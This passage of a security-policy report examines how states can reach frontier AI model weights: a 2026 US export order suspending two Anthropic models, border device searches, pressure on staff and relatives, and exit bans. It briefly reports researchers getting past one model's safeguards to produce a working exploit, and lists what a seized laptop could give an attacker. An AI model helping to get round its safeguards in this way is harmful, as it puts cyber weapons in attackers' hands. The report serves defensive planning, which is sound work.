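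In export law a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. The department had threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

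Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. Commerce usually controls exports through published rules, but it can use such a letter to tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never nearly so broadly. The letter was not public, but Anthropic announced it the same day, whereas Lavabit and Apple had been unable to speak so freely about their orders.

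The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, but gave no evidence.

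Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique. The technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The US government, other outside testers and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours probing Fable's safeguards before its release. The company argued that no leading developer could release anything if every such finding led to a recall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic later confirmed that the Amazon researchers had in one case obtained an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It still maintained that this showed no ability unique to Mythos. One successful exploit is more serious than the first statement suggested, but it doesn't show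 that the model could do anything its rivals could not.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The government had not previously used either to require a licence for all foreigners everywhere.

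It was less clear whether a person who types a prompt into Claude and reads the answer has received an export. American rules treat "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export, because the user never receives the technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

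The government could have argued that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology, because someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and use the replies to train another, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the same rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as a release, although an expert can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

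The legal case for export controls is much stronger for weights, because whoever receives the weights has the technology. But Rozenshtein observed that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, since Claude's ordinary users never receive the weights, and that some of those employees might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. No general American rule controlled exports of weights at the time. The Biden administration had written one in January 2025, and the Trump administration had abandoned it a few months later.

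Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked, among other things, whether he had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act and whether he had tested rival models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

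### How access came back

The department relaxed the order before any trial. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". He wrote that, in return for the exemptions, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models.

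On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, with a new safety filter for Fable. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after the company agreed to security commitments.

OpenAI is not publicly known to have received such an order, but the previous week it had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed partly because every developer had just seen what the Commerce Department could do by letter.

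### Regulation, or a threat to plan for

There is a good case that these were ordinary acts of government. Days before the June letter, Amodei himself had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the June order may be best understood as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and that it covered all foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available. The order also reduced the number of people who could lawfully handle the weights, as security teams want.

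Critics focused more on how little could stop an official's decision from taking effect. The August judgment found that the government had punished a company for its speech. The 17 former officials warned that the September ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies that it can use whenever someone reports a flaw.

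These views can be reconciled. A developer can accept that an order is lawful and still need to know what it would do if it received one. Whether a security framework should class a lawful order as an attack is a separate question. RAND's warning about companies whose own governments use state power at home was about theft of weights by cyber or physical means, but the US government used neither against Anthropic. It relied on a deadline, two social media posts and a letter, each of which took effect within days or hours.

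An export control can forbid a company to share its model weights but doesn't authorise officials to take a copy, whereas the Defense Production Act might, on a broad reading. Export controls still give the government bargaining power, because a company whose main product is offline has strong reasons to accept conditions. Those conditions could include access to weights, although nothing suggests that officials asked for it in June.

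The June order also shows how a home state can block ways for a developer to avoid other demands. The letter required a licence to send either model to any destination, so Anthropic could not lawfully have moved a copy of the weights to a data centre abroad without one. For two weeks it also needed a licence before its foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5. If those engineers had run the storage system, the company would have had to guard the weights without them.

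## Device searches and detention at borders

While the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was in force in June 2026, an employee who flew abroad with a copy of Fable 5 on a disk would have needed an export licence for it. The US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026) says that searching travellers' devices can uncover export-controlled information and stolen trade secrets. CBP officers can search people leaving the country as well as those arriving. No public record shows a border search for AI model weights, and the cases below concern a phone and a journalist's files.

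### Why the border is different

Inside the United States, police generally need a judge's warrant to search a phone, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* in 2014. The same court has long held that searches at the border are reasonable "simply by virtue of the fact that they occur at the border". It reasons that a state's interest in controlling what enters is strongest there, and that international travellers expect less privacy. In Britain, the Supreme Court accepted in 2015 that an island nation could justify unusual powers at its ports, because ports are natural places to find and deter terrorists. Hall (2026) notes in the official review *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that British police have almost no power inland to make people account for themselves as they can at ports.

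Travellers also face pressure that does not come from statute. A traveller may have a connecting flight in an hour and no lawyer to call, and if she is a foreigner, the officer may be able to send her home. She is also carrying years of messages on her phone.

### Rules in four places

| Place | Who can be searched | Duty to unlock a device | Main risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Any traveller | Yes, under CBP's directive | Officers keep the device, and a non-citizen may be refused entry |
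| United Kingdom (Schedule 7) | Any traveller at a port | Yes | Up to three months in prison, a fine, or both |
| Mainland China | People relevant to a state security inquiry | General duty to cooperate | Up to ten days' detention and a fine for obstruction |
| Hong Kong | People linked to a device in a national security case | Yes | Up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000 |

American officers need no suspicion for a basic search, in which they look through a device themselves. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the contents, which is called an advanced search, they need a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern. But the directive counts connecting equipment just to get past a password or encryption as part of a basic search.

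Officers may look only at what is on the device. They must disconnect it from the internet, and they may not use a traveller's passcode to open files stored only on a remote server. If they can't get in, they can keep the device, ordinarily for up to five days, but senior managers can extend this repeatedly. CBP must normally destroy its copies within 21 days of the search if it has no legal ground for keeping them. Another federal agency that helped decrypt the device may keep copies under its own powers, for example if they relate to national security. Under the directive, officers must treat business information as confidential, but by its own terms the directive gives nobody enforceable rights.

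CBP searched 55,318 devices in the year to September 2025, up from 47,047 the year before and 41,767 the year before that, according to Oliver's *U.S. border agents searching electronic devices is way up* (2026). Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* puts the number of travellers that year at more than 419 million, so about one in 7,600 had a device searched. Advanced searches remain relatively rare, according to Burgess and Cameron's *CBP Searched a Record Number of Phones at the US Border*. The risk is higher for non-citizens, who made up roughly 78 percent of those searched in the previous year, according to CP24's *Electronic device searches by U.S. border officials are on the rise* (2025). Many AI researchers in America are non-citizens.

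Schedule 7 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 lets police question any traveller at a port, airport or international rail station, without prior suspicion, to find out whether that person seems to be involved in terrorism. The traveller has no right to silence, and the questioning can last up to six hours. Police examined 2,714 people across the United Kingdom in the year to March 2026, 13 percent more than a year earlier, according to StopWatch's *Rise in terrorism searches downstream of protest arrests* (2026). The Home Office counted 60,127 examinations in Great Britain in 2012 and 2,552 in 2025.

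Hall writes that almost everyone examined in 2024 will have had to hand over their phone and its PIN. But only about one in 140,000 of that year's roughly 350 million air and sea passengers was examined, so a traveller is much less likely to be examined in Britain than to have a phone searched in America. Since 2020 police have also had a similar power, under a 2019 law, to examine travellers who might be working for a hostile state. That power would suit the case of an engineer suspected of taking a company's secrets to a foreign intelligence service better than Schedule 7 does.

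In mainland China, the revised Counter-Espionage Law lets state security officers inspect the electronic devices of people and organisations relevant to their work. Rules in force since July 2024 require approval from the head of a city-level state security office, and allow on-the-spot inspections in urgent cases. The Ministry of State Security denied that officers would check the phones of ordinary visitors, and the rules do limit inspections to relevant people, but China publishes no figures that would let outsiders check the denial. In 2019 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and other news organisations reported that guards at a crossing from Kyrgyzstan into Xinjiang were installing an app on travellers' phones that copied messages and contacts and searched for thousands of listed files.

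Hong Kong's rule, in force since 23 March 2026, lets police use its powers anywhere in the city, not only at the border. Schneier (2026), in *Hong Kong Police Can Force You to Reveal Your Encryption Keys*, relayed a US consulate alert that described the rule without mentioning a warrant. The Hong Kong Government replied that police normally need a warrant from a magistrate, based on reasonable grounds to suspect that the device holds evidence of a national security offence. According to its briefing to legislators, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026), police can also search without a warrant when getting one is not reasonably practicable.

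This rule is broader than the American one in two ways. Police can demand a password from anyone who owns the device, has used it, is authorised to access it or knows the password, so they could approach a company's IT administrator instead of the traveller. They can also search material that is "accessible by means of the equipment", which seems to include files on a remote server. A person cannot refuse to give the password on the ground of self-incrimination. Prosecutors generally cannot use the act of giving it as evidence against that person, but they can use whatever the police find on the device.

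### The NASA engineer's phone

Sidd Bikkannavar, an American-born engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, flew home from Chile in January 2017. At Houston airport, a CBP officer asked for his phone and its PIN. Bikkannavar explained that the phone belonged to the laboratory and that he was not allowed to give others access to it. The officer handed him a form stating that the agency could keep the phone if he did not cooperate. He gave up the PIN. The officer took the phone away for about half an hour, then returned it and told him that they had used "algorithms" to search its contents. Bikkannavar gave the phone to the laboratory's security staff, but he never learned what, if anything, had been copied.

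The officer didn't threaten Bikkannavar with prison or a fine. The prospect of losing the phone was enough to make him comply, even though the laboratory could easily have replaced it. He was also a citizen, so the officers could not have refused him entry. His employer's rule gave him a reason to object, but he had no way to make the officers accept the objection.

He and ten other travellers sued, in a case that became *Alasaad v. Mayorkas*. In 2019 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officers needed reasonable suspicion that a device contained digital contraband, such as child sexual abuse images, for either kind of search. The appeals court reversed this in February 2021. It held that basic searches need no suspicion, that advanced searches need no warrant, and that officers may look for evidence of border-related crimes as well as contraband. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

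Other appeals courts have set different limits. The court covering California, where several leading AI developers are based, allows warrantless searches only for digital contraband and requires reasonable suspicion for a forensic search. In New York, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*, the majority in *US v. Alisigwe* called phone searches "routine", while one judge agreed with the outcome but not with that conclusion. CBP accepts that local rulings may add requirements, and it applies the guidance for the place where the search begins. An engineer returning from Asia could therefore have more protection if searched in San Francisco than in Boston.

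### David Miranda's files

Police stopped David Miranda under Schedule 7 on 18 August 2013 while he was changing planes at Heathrow on his way from Berlin to Rio de Janeiro. His partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald, had been reporting on Edward Snowden's documents, and Miranda was carrying encrypted files from that material. MI5 had asked the police to stop him. Officers held him for nearly nine hours, the legal maximum at the time, and kept his laptop, phone, memory sticks and a hard drive. Miranda said they threatened him with prison if he did not give them his passwords.

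The government told the High Court that the drive held about 58,000 highly classified British documents. A police officer said the material was heavily encrypted and that her team had so far opened only about a third of the 60 gigabytes. The encryption slowed the police even though they had the drive and some of the detained man's passwords.

Miranda lost in the High Court in 2014. In January 2016 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had used their power lawfully and proportionately in his case. But it declared Schedule 7 incompatible with the right to freedom of expression for journalistic material, because no judge or other independent person had to approve searches of it. The court also narrowed the definition of terrorism, so that publishing something dangerous counts only if the person intends to endanger life or is reckless about it.

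The ruling helped later journalists but did not undo the seizure. The ruling also offers little to an AI company, because the court objected to the lack of protection for journalists and their sources, and a trade secret does not raise the same concern. Parliament had already cut the maximum examination to six hours in 2014. According to Hall's figures, 7 percent of examinations in 2024 lasted between five and six hours.

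### What a search could yield against an AI developer

An engineer has no reason to carry a frontier model's weights through an airport, but her laptop may still hold several things that would bring an attacker closer to them:

- **Open sessions.** Anyone who copies the login cookies on her laptop may be able to use her accounts without a password until the cookies expire, much as Yahoo's hackers did with forged ones.
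- **Security keys.** A hardware key is designed so that nobody can copy the secret inside it. But an officer who has the key, its PIN and her laptop can sign in as her for as long as he keeps them.
- **Messages.** These can show who is able to copy weights and how the company checks requests. They may also reveal which of those people are in debt.
- **Internal code.** It can reveal a model's architecture and the layout of the storage system.

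American officers may not use the first two to reach remote systems, so the greater danger there is that copied material ends up with another agency. Where no such rule exists, or where officers ignore it, they could use a session to enter the developer's network. Sessions that expire after a few hours would limit this risk, particularly when officers hold a device for days before they get into it.

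Foreign agents may also reach a device without a formal search. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that American investigators suspected Chinese officials of secretly copying a government laptop during Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's visit to Beijing in December 2007. The investigators were looking into whether someone had used the contents to try to break into the Commerce Department's computers. China denied it, and no public finding confirmed the suspicion. Nevo and colleagues nonetheless judged that a capable state would likely succeed in physically accessing devices outside the office.

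### Travel devices and suspended access

The usual precaution is to carry as little data as possible. The company lends the traveller a newly set up laptop and phone, with no saved passwords or old messages and only the documents she needs for the trip. Her account on these devices can read email but cannot reach internal code. When she returns, security staff assume that someone has tampered with the devices and erase them without connecting them to the internal network. She also has to leave her personal phone behind, or at least remove the work chat from it, because officers may search personal devices as well as company ones.

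Carrying empty devices does little good if she can still sign in remotely, because an officer could make her do so. Before she leaves, a colleague should switch off her remote access to code and weights, and nobody should switch it back on at her request while she is away. She can then truthfully tell an officer that she can't reach the files. The company loses her help in an emergency, so this works best for people whose colleagues can cover for them. It doesn't protect what she knows, and Schedule 7 obliges her to answer questions. It also doesn't help if a state pressures her employer by detaining her or banning her from leaving.

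### The risks of refusing or wiping

In Britain, a company that ordered its staff never to unlock a work device would be asking them to commit a crime. Muhammad Rabbani, who led the campaign group Cage, refused to give police his passwords at Heathrow in 2016, saying he was protecting a client's account of torture. A court convicted him the following year but gave him only a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay costs. The Home Office lists seven people convicted in 2025 whose main offence was under Schedule 7. In the United States, a citizen who refuses mostly risks a delay and the loss of the device, while a foreign colleague's refusal can affect whether she is admitted, as Berardi Immigration Law's *CBP Devices* warns.

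Erasing a device in front of an officer is more dangerous. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* describes criminal charges against a traveller over a phone wiped during a customs stop. He complained that officers had repeatedly denied him a lawyer, and the government argued that people not admitted to the country lack full constitutional protection against searches. Under American law, knowingly destroying property to keep officers from seizing it carries up to five years in prison. The law could apply to an administrator in California who remotely erases a laptop after hearing that officers have it. The administrator can safely cancel the laptop's access to the company's servers instead, which leaves the device unchanged.

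Giving a false password can also bring a longer sentence than giving none. In Hong Kong, the maximum is three years for misleading the police about a password and one year for withholding it. The safer time to erase a device is before the trip, as a routine for every traveller, so that an employee who obeys an officer's order has nothing important to reveal.

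## Pressure on employees and their relatives

A company's local staff are within a foreign state's reach for longer than employees who visit for a few days. In September 2021 Russian officials used pressure on local staff to make Google and Apple remove an app from their Russian stores. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had built the app to tell voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. The case did not involve AI model weights.

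### The ultimatum in Moscow

Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, had ordered both companies to block the app on 19 August because of its links to Navalny's outlawed foundation. On 16 September it threatened them with massive fines, according to Meduza (2021). The app disappeared from both stores the next day, as voting began in a parliamentary election. The Kremlin's spokesman called this "compliance with legal requirements", and Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that neither company had publicly explained its decision. The *New York Times* reported that officials had named particular Google employees in Russia whom they would prosecute. Associated Press reporting carried by Israel Hayom (2021) also cited a person with direct knowledge who described threats to prosecute individual Google staff.

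The *Washington Post* published a fuller account in March 2022, which Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown* quotes. Agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, where other guests and hotel security might protect her. The agents found her there and told her time was running out, and the app was gone within hours. Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time* reports that an Apple representative in Moscow faced similar threats. The *Post* relied on unnamed sources, but its account fits the earlier reports.

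Russia also imposed $120 million in fines on technology firms during its 2021 campaign, according to *Post* extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia*. The companies were large enough to afford the fines, but the threat to one woman worked in about a day. The regulator's order was legal compulsion, while the visit to her home was closer to coercion because officials had published no charge that connected her personally with the app.

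The threat to the executive gave colleagues outside Russia a reason to delete the app, which they could do whether or not she could. A state can therefore pressure a company whose servers are all abroad if someone the company cares about lives within the state's reach.

Even if an AI developer kept its weights out of a foreign office, officials could threaten sales staff there who had no way to copy a model until headquarters sent the file. This is easier to notice than frightening an engineer who can copy the file alone, because headquarters would know what the officials wanted and could ask its own government for help. The company would also be giving up much more than Google did, because it could never recall the copy. No public case shows how long a company would refuse to hand over a secret that valuable, or how long a state would imprison someone to get it.

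### Laws that keep staff within reach

A company can protect its local employees by moving them abroad, but a Russian law that came into force in 2021 makes this expensive. According to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022), since January 2022 foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia have had to set up a local legal entity, register with Roskomnadzor and offer a complaint form. If they refuse, the regulator can ban their advertising, remove them from search results, stop payments to them or block them. Gorodissky & Partners' *Russia demands 13 IT giants to obey new onshoring law* (2021) reports that the regulator first named 13 companies, including Google, Apple, Zoom and TikTok. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that Apple was the first to comply, and that by mid-February 2022 only Apple and Spotify had met every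 requirement.

Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, called rules that require internet firms to have local employees "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. WILMap (2021) listed Brazil, Poland, India, Turkey, Vietnam and Pakistan as having or considering such rules. Governments can also have an innocent reason to require a local representative, since courts need somebody to receive their orders. Germany already used this model against hate speech.

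The danger to staff depends on whom the state punishes when the company disobeys. SFLC.in's *Beyond Safe Harbor* contrasts the European Union's Digital Services Act, which fines the company up to 6 percent of its annual turnover, with India's 2021 social media rules, which require platforms with at least five million users in India to appoint three officers who live there. The chief compliance officer, one of the three, must be a senior employee and can go to prison for up to five years. Fortune (2021) quoted an industry representative who said that personal criminal liability made these jobs much harder to fill.

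In 2016 police in Brazil arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because the company had not handed over data from its messaging service WhatsApp. He spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA, an American think tank. WhatsApp said it did not have the information, so an employee can be jailed over a demand that nobody at the company can meet.

In August 2024, Elon Musk's social network X removed its remaining staff from Brazil, claiming that a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened to arrest its legal representative, according to ABC News' *X announces suspension of Brazil operations*. International IDEA's *Social media platform X is blocked in Brazil* (2024) describes how Moraes ordered X to appoint a new representative and the authorities blocked the site. Brazilians regained access in October, after X named a representative and paid its fines.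 Withdrawing its staff had protected them from arrest, but X could not stay in the Brazilian market without appointing someone the court could arrest.

Google eventually left Russia. After a court froze its main bank account there in March 2022, it moved most of the employees who wanted to stay with the company to other countries, Data Center Dynamics reported. *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship*, a Platforma policy paper by the digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda, reports that Apple removed at least 98 VPN apps, which help people get round censorship, from its Russian store in 2024 and 2025, while Google resisted more than 200 requests to remove such apps. The paper does not attribute Google's resistance to its departure from Russia, and Google still removed more than half of the search links that Russia asked it to drop in 2024.

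People who have never worked in a country can also be at risk from its government. In 2023 Russia put Andy Stone, an American spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, on a wanted list on charges that included abetting terrorism. CEPA warned that he would have to think carefully about travelling outside the United States because some countries still accept Russian extradition requests.

### Relatives as leverage

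A hostile police force may be unable to reach an engineer who lives abroad but able to reach her parents. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* uses the term "coercion by proxy" for threats against relatives or associates who remain in a person's country of origin. Coercion by proxy is one form of transnational repression, in which governments silence, threaten or harm people abroad.

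Freedom House's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) counted 126 new incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. China accounted for 319 of the 1,375, or about 23 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Vietnam and Russia were the next most active states in 2025, and that at least 54 governments have used transnational repression since 2014. The count covers direct physical acts, such as detentions and deportations, but not threats to relatives at home. Freedom House's research director, Yana Gorokhovskaia, said such threats are harder to track and validate, according to New Eurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’*.

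For *China Targets* (2025), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said that police or state security officers had also intimidated or questioned their relatives. For *On My Campus, I Am Afraid* (2024), Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong who were studying in Europe and North America. Almost a third said that officials had harassed their families over the students' activism. The officials had threatened to take away relatives' passports, get them fired, and block their promotions or pensions. These samples can't show how common such pressure is, because the researchers sought out people who were already targets or worried about becoming targets.

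Other governments have also targeted people abroad through their relatives. In 2017 Saudi Arabia barred two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former senior intelligence official who now lives in Canada, from leaving the country. The authorities arrested them in 2020, and a court sentenced them to nine and six and a half years in prison. The family says the purpose is to force him to return. The case is especially relevant because Aljabri left with knowledge of state secrets. In 2021 US prosecutors alleged that Iranian officials had offered money to relatives of a journalist in New York to invite her to a third country, where agents could seize her. Her relatives refused the offer.

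Most of these targets are critics whom a government wants to silence, so it succeeds if they do nothing. To steal weights, an engineer has to act, perhaps several times, without alerting her colleagues, and risk prison where she lives. Threats that stop someone from attending a protest may not be enough to make her do this. But the government would need only one successful theft, whereas it has to keep a critic quiet for years.

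### Exit bans

An exit ban is a state order that bars a named person from leaving the country but does not detain them. Chinese law allows exit bans over unsettled civil lawsuits as well as criminal investigations. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law also lets the state security ministry stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if it thinks their departure could endanger national security or seriously harm the national interest. The US State Department has warned that travellers often learn of a ban only when they try to leave, and may have no way to contest it.

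Officials can use an exit ban on one person to pressure another. In June 2018 Victor and Cynthia Liu, both American citizens, flew to China to see a sick grandfather. Police detained their mother and barred Victor and Cynthia from leaving. The siblings said the authorities wanted to force their estranged father, Liu Changming, a former bank executive accused of fraud, to return. China let them leave in September 2021, although their father had not come back.

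Two Chinese exit bans on Americans became public in July 2025, though neither person is known to have held AI secrets. The *Washington Post* reported that China had kept an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving after he travelled there to see family, reportedly because he had not mentioned his government job on his visa application. Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its bankers, Chenyue Mao, from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case.

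In the cases involving AI staff, the apparent aim was to keep know-how in China rather than to extract a foreign company's secrets. In March 2025 The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding the passports of some research staff. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred the chief executive and the chief scientist of Manus from leaving. Manus makes AI agents and had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Regulators were reviewing the sale, and in April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo it. Manus built its product largely on other firms' models, so the dispute was more about ownership and talent than weights. Although the two founders had moved their business abroad, China could still stop them from leaving when they returned to meet officials.

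If officials barred a foreign developer's engineer from leaving the country, the company could suspend her remote access so that she could not be used to copy files. Officials could then offer to let her leave if the company cooperated. It might not recognise the offer, because an official could mention the company's local investment plans in one meeting and her unpaid tax in another.

### The claim that China presses AI researchers

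*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes a strong claim that AI researchers already face such pressure. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security risks of AI, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists. They write that China's Ministry of State Security routinely uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland as sources. On their account, the pressure starts with small punishments, such as limiting relatives' health care or careers, and can escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives, and intimidating the person in the United States. They say this happens to US citizens of Chinese origin as well as to Chinese nationals.

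The report covered in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relies mostly on anonymous sources for its evidence about relatives. One former senior national security executive described a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory, where Chinese students panicked because they had missed a compulsory online check-in. The executive suggested that a missed check-in might mean "your mom's insulin medicine doesn't show up". The story passed from a dormitory assistant to counterintelligence staff before it reached the executive, and it did not involve theft. A former senior intelligence official said that China had acquired unpublished Google research in cases that are not public, but that account does not indicate that anyone threatened a relative. Perrigo quotes OpenAI's reply that the report's claims about its security "appear outdated", but the reply did not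 address pressure on staff.

In later testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) said that insiders believe hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. This claim came from Gladstone's report, so the testimony does not independently confirm it. Mahmood also argued that China's National Intelligence Law leaves Chinese researchers little choice but to cooperate, a reading that many lawyers would consider too simple.

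Chinese agents have used relatives to put pressure on someone in the United States, but the target in the proven case was not an AI researcher. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that China had threatened and arrested relatives of people it wanted to bring home under a programme called Fox Hunt. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that China had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers, and gave Fox Hunt as the example of coercion. But the FBI press conference that Lohn cites was about a former Chinese official living in New Jersey. Agents had brought his elderly father from China to persuade him to return, and someone later left a note at his house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he accepted ten years in prison. A jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the scheme in 2023.

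The best-known court case about AI secrets involved no reported threat to relatives. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI work, including how its data centres operate, but these were not model weights. According to Mahmood, Ding acted after an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers. Prosecutors said he had business ambitions, negotiating for a senior job at a Chinese start-up and then founding his own.

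Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer at China's Ministry of State Security, used a similar approach. He tried to get jet-engine secrets from a GE Aviation engineer by inviting the engineer to give a paid lecture in China. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021.

There is no publicly documented case of anyone taking AI secrets, including weights, through threats to an employee's relatives. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since victims have good reasons to stay silent and officials may keep such cases classified. Open trials are slightly more informative, because a defendant who had acted out of fear for his family would have a reason to say so, at least when seeking a lighter sentence. Developers can reasonably plan for this method without assuming that it is common in AI laboratories.

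### Should employers screen by nationality?

Supporters of stricter screening point to the number of researchers who could be pressured. Mahmood says that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and that most of them are probably Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that nearly 50 percent of all top-tier researchers come from China. Both figures come from MacroPolo, a research group that studied people with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. The figures are based on where people went to university, so they don't show how many are still Chinese citizens, have close relatives in China, or can copy weights.

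Harris and Harris want employers to ask about family locations and travel, monitor staff communications, and review personal phones and laptops. They also suggest expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories give selected foreigners limited access to classified work. They do not propose a ban by nationality. They worry that the people most exposed to pressure include some of the best researchers, so removing them would weaken the projects the screening is supposed to protect.

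Opponents point to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to prosecute trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Prosecutors soon charged academics who had allegedly failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted, though many cases were still pending. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, that year. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

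The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, defended his colleagues' motives but said the programme had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Defenders of the initiative can point to Xu's conviction as evidence that the threat was real, but the case against him rested on his conduct, and prosecutors could have brought it without a programme named after a country.

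Suspicion of employees can also do wider harm, which is harder to measure. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China recruit, and advised Congress to make the country more welcoming. An engineer who moves back to Beijing because her employer treats her as a suspect takes what she knows with her, even if no spy has threatened her.

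A nationality rule would also be a poor match for the supposed danger. A ban on Chinese nationals would miss naturalised engineers with family in China, Russian or Iranian engineers with relatives at home, and any engineer threatened by a local gang. Extending the ban to everyone of Chinese descent would be racial discrimination. American law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs that carry official security requirements. This may be partly why Harris and Harris want an executive order authorising hiring and firing based on background checks. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order came closer to a nationality ban by barring Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, although it covered nearly every country.

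Screening employees by family ties is more accurate, but it creates records that are dangerous if stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen millions of background-check records from its personnel office. The forms listed applicants' relatives and foreign contacts. Anyone who stole similar records from an AI developer would learn which employees to pressure and through whom.

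### Protecting the employee

A developer can also make threats against its staff less useful by letting fewer people copy weights, since most work on a model does not require reading them in full.

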